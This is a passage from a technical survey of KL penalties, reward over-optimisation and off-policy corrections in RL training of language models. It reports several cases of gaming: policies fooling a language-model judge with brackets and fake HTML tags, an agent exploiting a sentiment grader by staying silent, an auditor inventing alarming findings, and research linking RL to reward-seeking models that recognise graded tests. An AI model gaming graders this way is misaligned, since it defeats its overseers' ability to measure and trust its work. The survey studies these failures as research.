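For Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched resetting the reference model. Lowering β to β/i at stage i while keeping the original reference helped, but less than resetting did. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that training takes. Once the reward levels off within a stage, the gradients shrink and the policy settles in a region where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. They found that the weaker reward model was more accurate in such regions, so the next stage had a better starting point. Reaching such a region requires training well past the point where the reward stops rising, which takes many more steps.

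The advantage did not carry over to a second task, which was to follow general instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. Resets did better than a fixed reference for the smallest of three Qwen2.5 models, by 17.4% to 16.9%, but worse for the other two. A reset is a reasonable response to a stalled run, but the evidence doesn't support resetting on a schedule by default.

### A moving-average reference

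Instead of jumping to the current policy, the reference can follow it gradually. Zhang and Ba use an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights:

reference weights ← η × reference weights + (1 − η) × policy weights

They recommend η = 0.99 with an update every 10 training steps. Each update replaces 1% of the reference, so the original weights' contribution falls by half after 69 updates, or about 690 steps. The method uses no more memory than a frozen reference, because the averaged weights replace the frozen copy.

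Like resets, a moving average limits speed and not total distance. Zhang and Ba analyse the case where the reward gradient stays constant and the reference updates at every step. It follows from their equations that the policy ends up moving at a constant fraction of its unpenalised speed:

(1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ)

Here α is the learning rate and λ measures how sharply the KL rises in the direction of movement. With η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01, the policy moves at half the speed it would have without the penalty, for as long as the gradient lasts. With a frozen reference (η = 1), the policy eventually stops, because the penalty grows until it balances the reward. The same analysis gives an upper limit on β. If αβλ exceeds 1 + η in any direction, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and training becomes unstable.

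In Zhang and Ba's tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, replacing the frozen reference with a moving one raised average accuracy over six mathematics test sets from 50.3% to 52.8%. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts was correct also rose, which suggests that the model didn't lose variety as it gained accuracy. Checkers graded the answers in these tests, so the results give little evidence about whether a moving reference is safe with a reward model that the policy can exploit.

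The reference can even be the policy that sampled the current batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) includes GRPO runs that train networks from scratch, so there is no starting model worth staying close to. Training was stable with the batch's own sampler as the reference and β = 0.04. Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when the only reward came at the end of each attempt. Like PPO's clipping, this penalty limits how far repeated updates on a batch move the policy. The result shows that some such limit was necessary, but it is not evidence for a penalty tied to an original model.

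### The case for no penalty

*DAPO* set β to zero for its mathematics training. *Scaling Up RL* summarises the argument that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning naturally moves far from its starting point, so penalising that movement hinders training. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the reports on GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open-weight models from 2025, dropped the penalty for similar reasons. Mittal and colleagues cite *ScaleRL*, a 2025 study of how RL results grow with compute, among works that found better performance with β = 0. However, none of *DAPO*'s step-by-step additions tests the penalty separately, so its high score is not evidence for or against the penalty.

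Without the penalty, there is also no need to keep the reference model in memory or run a forward pass to compute its log-probabilities. For a 7-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, that saves 14 GB. It saves almost no memory if training adjusts only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the model, because switching them off recovers the reference model. Dropping the penalty often saves little time too. In mathematics runs on eight GPUs, Ackermann and colleagues measured 7.4 seconds to generate a batch of answers and 0.06 seconds for a policy update. A forward pass takes less time than an update, so skipping the reference model's pass would have reduced the running time by less than 1%.

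Whether the penalty helps depends heavily on the type of grader. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with a reward model on AlpacaFarm, and with either an exact rule or a language-model judge on GSM8K. The AlpacaFarm scores are the share of answers that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to reference answers, and the GSM8K scores are accuracy on test questions.

| Grader | Model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty |
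|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Exact rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Exact rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The penalty helped in every run with a learned grader. In the worst case without it, the policy could no longer solve problems it had solved before training. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. With the exact rule, the penalty made little difference to the larger model and hurt the smaller one. However, they didn't tune β for GSM8K, and a value below their 0.05 might not have hurt the smaller model. These are small models, and a stronger judge would be harder to fool.

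An exact rule doesn't remove every problem. In a penalty-free run on harder mathematics problems, accuracy on the questions that were initially hardest for the model rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Accuracy on the easiest questions kept improving slightly.

### Stability with an exact checker

Even when the reward is reliable, a small penalty can keep training stable. Zhang and Ba needed a small positive β to prevent collapse when they trained all the model's weights. In the NVIDIA team's runs without a penalty, entropy fell sharply early on and stayed low. A penalty with β = 0.0001, *DAPO*'s higher clipping limit, and an entropy bonus that switched on only when needed each reduced the fall. The team combined the penalty with *DAPO*'s clipping. *Scaling Up RL* argues that dropping the penalty suits base models with no SFT, whereas its own run began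 from a model that already reasoned well and so had more ability to lose. It did not directly compare the two kinds of starting model.

By contrast, Mittal and colleagues' runs were stable without a penalty. When they added one, lower values of β gave better accuracy and steadier training. But the reference model in that test was a sharpened version of the starting model, which made its likely answers even more likely. Training towards such a reference was unstable even with no task reward, so the test is weak evidence against an ordinary penalty.

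The age of the samples used for training may explain part of the disagreement. Mittal and colleagues used fresh samples for every update, and on-policy RL often keeps a model fairly close to its starting point without a penalty. The NVIDIA team made four updates per batch and trained for much longer. Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, which used older samples, were stable only with a penalty.

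Ackermann and colleagues penalised the size of the policy gradient instead of KL. This steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the policy causes a large change in the score. To estimate the penalty's effect, the code computes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny distance along it and computes the gradient again. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty in all seven settings in the table above, with 59.2% for the 3B model on AlpacaFarm and 67.8% for the 1.5B model with the judge. The supporting theory assumes continuous actions, whereas tokens are discrete, and the method could favour a reward peak that is broad but wrong.

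Published recipes still differ on whether to use a KL penalty. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, kept it for stability, according to Ackermann and colleagues, and Mittal and colleagues list DeepSeek R1 among the large recipes that used one. The experiments fit DeepSeek's finding for V3.2 that the best strength depends on the domain. With an exact checker and fresh samples, β = 0 is a sensible first setting, and a small penalty is worth trying if entropy collapses or the samples come from an older version of the model. With a reward model or a judge, the evidence favours starting with a penalty and lowering β only while an independent score keeps improving.

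## What a small KL divergence does not guarantee

A KL penalty can be correctly coded and meet its target while the model gets worse. The three-answer example shows how. Here are the best policies for several values of β, now scored by the true quality that training never sees:

| β | KL, nats | Measured reward | True quality | Correlation of reward with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0 | 0.35 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
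| 2 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.221 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.177 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.38 | −0.167 | −0.70 |

The last column explains why true quality rises and then falls. As the penalty weakens, the change in true quality per unit of 1/β equals the covariance of reward and quality among the policy's current answers. The covariance starts out positive because most of the reference model's answers are the useless A, and the grader correctly scores B above A. As A becomes rarer, the choice is increasingly between B and C, which the grader ranks in the wrong order, so the covariance turns negative. A developer who checked the grader only on the reference model's answers would find it mildly informative and would not foresee the problem.

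### Over-optimisation in practice

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern with GPT-3 models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for the annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and tracked the gold score as training went on. With d for the square root of the KL from the initial policy, and constants a and b fitted separately for each method, the gold scores followed

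RL: d (a − b ln d)

best-of-n: d (a − b d)

The RL curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b). Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the formula predicts that a run loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak, compared with four times for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 (6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (10 nats). The RL formula cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

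Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its coefficient, the gold score still depended only on the KL divergence the run had reached. The penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL without raising the gold score. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. It need not conflict with the experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, in which runs with a penalty beat runs without one for every learned grader, because the runs without a penalty may have gone past their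 peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found this decline in gold score with direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. The gold score was the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. The RL formula fitted the results, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

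Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much KL a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation σ, and M comparisons reveal something about them. The gain in quality is then at most

σ √( 2 min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where K is the KL budget and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, more divergence cannot raise this ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more nats.

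They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit about equally well. Growth in proportion to M or its square root fit much worse. They selected or reweighted answers sampled from the reference model and did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues found that RL uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL budget in nats chosen for one method doesn't apply to the other.

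### Extreme scores at almost no KL

These curves show quality falling as KL grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can also go wrong while its KL is close to zero if the grader's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

The construction is simple. Pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of answers scoring above it to c/t, leaving the other answers in their old proportions. The average reward rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of the answers now scores at least t. The cost in KL is roughly (c/t) times the log of how much more common those answers have become. Here is the cost of gaining at least about 10 points, for a heavy tail where the reference exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and a light one where it does so with probability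 e^(−t):

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t after the change | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can achieve the same gain in average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The closed-form optimal policy doesn't exist in this case, because its normalising constant is infinite for every β. If true quality is light-tailed, the change in average quality approaches zero as the KL divergence does, so in the limit the extra reward comes entirely from error in the reward.

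The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow during an ordinary penalised run. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, though one plot for random token sequences was ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting. Writing the best sequence 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, but this evidence suggests that the heavy-tail failure is more of a risk with badly designed rewards than in ordinary RLHF.

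Bounding the reward removes this failure, because the square-root limit on the gain then applies and a tiny KL allows only a tiny gain. But clipping the reward discards useful information when large values are real. If a trading agent's profits were clipped, for example, training would penalize a huge loss no more than a loss at the clipping limit. A bounded reward also doesn't prevent the ordinary rise and fall, which occurs in the three-answer example even though the grader never gives more than 2.

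Kwa and colleagues also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality indefinitely. Gao's team saw quality fall, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in that work depended on quality. Light tails and zero average bias do not guarantee that quality rises. For example, if the grader is noisy on mediocre answers and exact on excellent ones, selecting for ever higher scores mostly returns mediocre answers that the grader overrated by chance.

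### A reference that is only an imitation

The penalty measures distance from a model trained to imitate human text, but developers usually place their trust in the people being imitated. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be close to the imitator without being close to those people, even when the imitator is close to them. Suppose people never take some action, the imitator gives it probability 0.005, and the tuned policy copies the imitator exactly. The KL of the policy from the imitator is zero, and the KL of the people from the imitator is 0.005 nats. But the KL of the policy from the people is infinite, because the policy sometimes takes an action that people never take.

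Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators and gives shorter programs more prior weight. Any hypothesis that predicts the demonstrators well can be modified so that they choose reward-maximising actions once some event E happens. If nothing like E has happened before, both hypotheses fit the data equally well. The modified one is Δ bits longer, so it has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. A policy that waits for E and then maximises reward therefore incurs a total KL of at most about Δ bits (0.69Δ nats), however long it goes on acting.

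This bound does not depend on how careful the demonstrators were. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened before, and new ones keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B as the reference. An RL agent played a teacher in a dialogue, Mixtral wrote the student's replies, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive replies. A hard limit capped the agent's KL divergence from the reference at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode. An empty reply counted as neutral and received a reward of 0.5, and the agents learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. With a 20-nat limit, the agent used much of the allowed divergence early to establish the silence, then maintained it with almost no further divergence. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untuned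 model's transcripts better than this agent's 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time.

Longer episodes with the same total KL budget had a lower KL per token, but empty replies were at least as frequent, so the total is the better number to watch. The evidence for the central claim is more indirect. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues judge it implausible that as many as 1 in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly stay silent, but nobody measured this. Mixtral is also not an ideal Bayesian imitator, and a grader that gives half marks for silence is easy to fix.

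One proposed remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator assigns, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If one of those hypotheses is correct, no action gets more probability than the demonstrator would give it, so a small KL from the imitator implies a small KL from the demonstrator. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for language models. The agent would also sometimes have to stop and ask for help, though in theory less often over time.

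### Rare and brief changes

A small KL divergence also doesn't rule out a large relative increase in a rare behaviour. KL is an average over answers and prompts, and people often divide it by the number of tokens as well. If a behaviour has probability q under the reference and a larger but still small probability α under the policy, it adds roughly α ln(α/q) nats before that division, which can be small even when α is many times q.

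- A behaviour that goes from one answer in a million to one in a thousand costs about 0.006 nats. A service that writes a million answers a day would then produce it a thousand times a day.
- A policy that reacts to a trigger in one prompt out of 10,000, with a response costing 20 nats, adds 0.002 nats to the average over prompts.
- An agent that raises the probability of one decisive token, such as the one that confirms a deletion, from 1% to 99% pays 4.5 nats. Over 2,000 tokens this averages 0.002 nats per token.

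None of these would stand out in a log where the KL is 10 or 20 nats. Conversely, changing "sure" to "certainly" can add as much KL as starting to delete files, because KL measures how predictable the new text was under the reference model, not what the text does. Gao and colleagues make both points and conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing how hard different methods have optimised.

Logging the highest KLs for individual prompts and tokens, as well as the mean, would expose the second and third cases. It would help less with the first, because the behaviour may not appear in a sample.

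### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio π/π_ref, so making an already exaggerated answer ten times more common always adds the same 2.3 nats per occurrence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this is too weak, because a reward model fitted to the reference's answers is least reliable on answers the reference seldom gives. They use the *chi-squared divergence*:

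χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ Σ π_ref(y) ( π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 )²

Apart from constants, this is the average over the policy's answers of the ratio itself. The best policy changes accordingly. As long as no probability reaches zero, it multiplies each answer's reference probability by 1 + (r − reference average)/β, which is linear in the reward where the KL version is exponential. In the three-answer example:

| Policy | B | C | Measured reward | True quality |
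|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best β for true quality, KL penalty | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Best β for true quality, chi-squared penalty | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| KL penalty with the same measured reward as the row above | 0.37 | 0.46 | 1.29 | −0.09 |

The KL penalty does not reach 0.43 at any value of β. The chi-squared penalty does better because C is rare under the reference and can become common only if its probability ratio to the reference is large. It still fails when β is very small, because the policy then always writes C.

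Huang and colleagues combined the two penalties in χPO, a method for preference pairs. It changes one line of direct preference optimisation, replacing ln(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + ln(π/π_ref). They proved that the trained policy performs comparably to any policy whose typical answers the data covers well, even if the data covers other policies badly. Methods that use only KL lack this guarantee. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the best policy. χPO addresses errors from too little data, so it does not help if annotators consistently prefer the misleading answer. Nor is there a known way to find the ideal β from the data.

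The chi-squared penalty also limits how much training can raise the probability of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. With rewards of 0 or 1 and β = 0.1, a correct solution can become at most 11 times more likely, so one that starts at 1 in 1,000 stays near 1%. The KL penalty allows a factor of up to 22,000. The chi-squared penalty is therefore a sensible candidate when rewards come from a reward model, but a doubtful one when they come from an exact checker. A better grader avoids this trade-off, and neither Kwa's team nor Cohen's expects an ordinary KL penalty to substitute for one.

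### Loss of variety

A training run can also produce good answers but too few kinds of them, a problem called *mode collapse*. Whether a KL penalty prevents it depends partly on how the term is defined. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* says the penalty does prevent it, because no answer's probability falls to zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the penalised optimum often puts nearly all its probability on one kind of answer. Both are right, because the other answers can have probabilities that are above zero but negligible.

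GX-Chen and colleagues give two reasons, both of which follow from the closed form. First, with a β as low as 0.001, even tiny differences in reward become huge differences in probability. Second, equally rewarded answers keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, so a correct solution that the reference writes 20% of the time stays 100 times as likely as one it writes 0.2% of the time, however small β is.

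*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse to reverse KL, which lets a policy ignore some of the good answers, and calls forward KL the ideal solution. But switching the penalty to forward KL does not help the rarer solution, because the best policy under either penalty keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected reward and says that KL only opposes it. To remove that pressure, the paper divides each outcome's reward by its current probability.

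GX-Chen and colleagues change the target instead. Their method, MARA, picks a good answer that the reference often gives and raises the reward of rarer good answers until all of them are equally likely under the optimal policy. In the example above with β = 0.1, the rarer solution needs a bonus of 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46. They report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. MARA has the opposite effect to a chi-squared penalty because it promotes the rare, high-scoring answers on which a learned grader is least reliable, so it suits graders that are hard to fool.

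### Whether RL only sharpens the base model

Loss of variety is part of a larger dispute about what RL adds. On the *distribution sharpening* view, RL mostly makes a model more confident in answers it already favoured. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an observation behind much of this dispute, that training with checkers often raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt but lowers the chance of solving it in many. Suppose a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 5%, and training changes these rates to 100% and 0%. The average single-attempt success rate rises from 7.5% to 50%, but the average chance of at least one success in 64 attempts falls from 98% to 50%.

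Mittal and colleagues tested the strong claim that sharpening alone could deliver the gains. For 3-billion-parameter models on easier mathematics, methods that search for likely answers without training sometimes came close to RL with a task reward. On harder competition problems with a 4-billion-parameter model, those methods did worse than ordinary sampling, and RL with a task reward consistently did best. So the grader supplies information that the model's own confidence does not. This doesn't settle whether RL creates new abilities, because the optimum under a KL penalty is by definition a reweighting of the reference model, and reweighting can turn an answer that the reference gives once in a million samples into the usual one.

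It is easier to tell whether a behavior is new when the pre-training data is fully known. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pre-trained a network on chains of elementary symbol-rewriting steps and then rewarded only correct final answers. They could check every step, and after RL the network solved held-out problems. An artificial grammar is very different from the pre-training data of a large language model, which nobody can fully list.

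### Judging a run

The independent score used to choose β is also needed to evaluate the finished run, with enough samples to detect a change in quality. In the three-answer example, true quality falls from 0.221 at β = 2 to 0.177 at β = 1, and distinguishing that drop from noise with reasonable confidence would take about 2,000 graded answers from each policy. Choosing the best of many checkpoints by the same score mildly optimises for that score, so the final figure should come from fresh prompts or a different judge.

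The reason for a change is usually easier to find in the text than in a single score. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. Their first two rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They switched to a judge that compares two investigations of the same target, and added targets with nothing to find, which were needed to keep false alarms rare. Realism, which they scored but did not optimise, rose from 4.6 to 14.0.

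To see what the auditor had learned, Rosu and Wang used a small model to summarise the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts. They then grouped the summaries into 14 named types and tracked each type's share over training. Counting by machine matters because reading a few samples finds only common faults. A person who reads 100 answers has a 90% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000, and would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

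*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common during RL. One trait worth tracking is *reward-seeking*, which means doing whatever the model believes its grader rewards. Apollo Research found that production RL increases this trait. A reward-seeking model can do well on any test it recognises as graded, so some test prompts should look like ordinary use.

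## Training on samples from an older or slightly different copy of the model

The policy gradient is exact only for text sampled from the current policy. Large RL runs rarely meet this condition, even when they are intended to be on-policy. The text usually comes from a copy of the model that is a few updates old, and the generation software computes slightly different probabilities from the training software. Either discrepancy can ruin a run even if its grader and KL penalty are sound.

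### Samples from older weights

In a synchronous run, generation and training alternate. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a March 2026 survey of 16 open-source RL libraries, notes that the trainer can't start computing a gradient until every completion in the batch is finished, so one very long answer can leave most of the GPUs idle. Asynchronous systems generate and train at the same time, usually on separate GPUs. The policy is therefore updated some number of times between generating a completion and training on it, and practitioners call this number the *policy lag*.

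Most of the speedup from training on older samples comes with a small lag. In AReaL, an asynchronous system that Fu and colleagues published in 2025, allowing samples to lag by at most one model version increased throughput by a factor of 2.1, compared with 2.8 for two versions and only 3.0 for sixteen. A 7-billion-parameter model reached the same mathematics score in 25 hours instead of 58.

Training agents on long tasks leads to larger lags. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, note that some coding episodes finish in minutes while others last hours or days. Some systems also change the weights partway through a completion. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout* describes an option that pauses unfinished completions, swaps in the new weights and resumes, so the beginning and end of one answer can come from different versions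 of the model.

In *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024), Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues made an early study of how well RLHF tolerates samples from older copies of the model. Older samples gave a worse training signal. Online DPO, which applies direct preference optimisation to pairs of answers the model recently wrote, was the most tolerant of the algorithms they compared. Larger policies also tolerated old samples better than smaller ones. Using samples that were only slightly out of date, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chatbot about 40% faster than a synchronous run and matched its final quality.

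### Different probabilities from the same weights

Even when the sampler and the trainer use the same weights, they can compute different probabilities for the same text. Developers generate text with an engine built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with separate training software. The two programs add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the result because floating-point addition rounds at each step.

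Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, show how the grouping of additions can change the result in bfloat16, the low-precision number format common in these models. Just above 2, the next number the format can represent is 2.015625. Adding 0.0078125 to 2 gives a value exactly halfway between the two, which rounds to 2. Adding 0.0078125 again also gives 2. But adding the two small numbers together first, then adding their sum to 2, gives 2.015625. A network performs billions of such additions, and the engine that generates one token at a time groups them differently from a trainer that processes the whole text in parallel.

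Other sources of disagreement are larger. Developers often run the sampler at reduced precision to make it faster. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, the two programs can pick different subnetworks for the same token. Either program may also contain a bug.

Small errors can have a disproportionately large effect on training. Engineers at Hugging Face tested a new asynchronous trainer with a very simple reward, minus the number of tokens in the answer, which any working algorithm should learn within a handful of steps. *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) reports that the run failed to converge. The trainer and generator used different numerical precision, and the resulting differences in token probabilities triggered PPO's clipping even where the policy had not really changed. *Diagnosing Training-Inference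 Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) separates this mismatch from policy lag by comparing ordinary runs with a setting in which the two programs agree exactly. It found that small token-level disagreements alone could make training collapse.

### Why the exact correction fails on long answers

The importance ratio of the whole answer, which is the product of its token ratios, corrects in principle for any difference between the policy and the sampler, but small differences compound over a long answer. Suppose the policy gives every token of a 4,000-token answer a probability 0.1% higher than the sampler did. Each token ratio is only 1.001, but their product is about 55. If every probability were 0.1% lower instead, the product would be about 0.018. Two equally good answers can therefore have weights in the update that differ by a factor of about 3,000.

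If the 0.1% errors had random signs, most of them would cancel and the product would typically stay within about 6% of 1. But the errors often have the same sign. For example, a policy that has become more confident since the sampler's last update gives slightly higher probability to most of the tokens the sampler is likely to choose.

*Effective sample size* (ESS) expresses the damage as the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative as the batch:

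ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Four weights of 1 give an ESS of 4. Weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 10 give 1.06, because one sample decides nearly everything. The table shows what to expect from 512 answers of 4,000 tokens each, if the differences in log-probability are independent from token to token and follow a bell curve:

| Typical difference per token, nats | KL per answer, nats | Effective sample size, out of 512 |
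|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 510 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 343 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 103 |
| 0.05 | 5 | A handful |

Real ratios can be worse, because their tails are heavier than the calculation assumes. Huang and colleagues found in *Stable Asynchrony* that stale samples in mathematics, reasoning and tool-use tasks produced heavy-tailed ratios, so a few attempts dominated each update.

### Weights that give up exactness

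Practical methods accept some bias to reduce variance. Below, ρ_t is the ratio π/μ for token t, and T is the length of the answer.

| Method | Weight on the gradient of token t | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full sequence ratio | ρ_1 × … × ρ_T | Extreme variance |
| Token ratio | ρ_t | Ignores mismatch in the rest of the text |
| GSPO | (ρ_1 × … × ρ_T)^(1/T), with clipping | Shrinks real differences between answers |
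| Truncated importance sampling (TIS) | min(ρ_t, C) | Underweights tokens the sampler rarely writes |
| Token masking (IcePop) | ρ_t inside a set range, otherwise 0 | Discards tokens |
| Sequence masking | The sequence ratio inside a set range, otherwise 0 | Discards whole answers |

Besides leaving out how likely the policy was to write the preceding text, the token ratio leaves out how the policy would continue. In the three-answer example where B and C begin with "Yes", the reference model's average reward after that token is 1.17. The best policy for β = 1 continues to C more often, and its average reward would be 1.35. If the samples come from the reference model, they understate the policy's average reward after "Yes", and a ratio on "Yes" alone does not correct this.

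In a 2025 paper that introduced GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team argue that because the reward is given for the whole answer, the ratio should be computed over the whole answer too. GSPO takes the T-th root of the product of the token ratios, which gives their geometric mean, so the weight of 55 in the example above becomes 1.001. It also uses a very narrow clipping range, only a few ten-thousandths on either side of 1. The example's 1.001 is above that range, so if the answer had a positive advantage, all 4,000 tokens would lose their gradient. The root keeps updates a reasonable size, but the result is no longer an importance ratio and doesn't correct for the difference between the sampler and the policy.

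Truncated importance sampling (TIS) weights each token's gradient by the token ratio, up to a cap, whereas PPO's clipping can remove the gradient entirely. Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed TIS in 2025 for the gap between generation and training software, and verl, SkyRL and OpenRLHF soon adopted it. Suppose the sampler gives a token probability 0.01 and the policy gives it 0.10. The token's ratio is 10, and the ratio for all the other tokens together is 0.90/0.99 = 0.91. A cap of 2 reduces the variance of the weight from 0.82 to 0.01, but the rare token then gets only a fifth of its correct weight.

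Many asynchronous systems use two ratios. The trainer rescores the sampler's text with the weights it had before the current round of updates, π_old. The loss then multiplies π_old/μ, which corrects for the sampler's distribution μ, by PPO's clipped term, which contains π/π_old. If the π_old/μ factor is left out, the mistake is easy to miss because every remaining ratio is 1 and the clip fraction is zero at the first update, just as in an on-policy run, even though the text came from a different distribution.

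Ritter and colleagues object that caps and masks increasingly depart from policy-gradient theory, and that developers designed and tested them only for GRPO's loss. Their evidence that other losses do better comes later in this section.

### Making the two programs agree

Developers can also reduce the rounding errors that contribute to the mismatch by switching both programs from bfloat16 to float16. Float16 keeps 11 significant binary digits instead of 8, which makes rounding errors eight times smaller, but the largest number it can represent is also much smaller. According to Marek and Ryabinin, the switch greatly reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it.

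Exact agreement between the sampler and the trainer requires *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, to add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size. The first open demonstrations were small. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes training the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with a sampler and trainer that matched bit for bit.

Zhang and colleagues at Google have since done it across 64 TPU chips. They fixed the order of addition within and between chips, used one shared procedure to turn the network's outputs into log-probabilities, and made the trainer reuse the sampler's forward computation with its own gradient rules. They also describe a way to find where a mismatch enters. After the sampler has written a text token by token, the same engine scores the full text in one pass, and then the trainer scores it. A difference between the log-probabilities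 from sampling and those from the engine's single pass points to the engine, and a difference between the single pass and the trainer points to the boundary with the trainer.

In *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured 8.7% lower generation throughput with exact agreement on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and kept the generation step for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash within 10% of the fast version. Marek and Ryabinin call exact agreement impractical because it greatly slows generation, but these figures suggest otherwise, at least for teams that use a supported model. Exact agreement is still not an option for anyone who wants to run the sampler at lower precision than the trainer.

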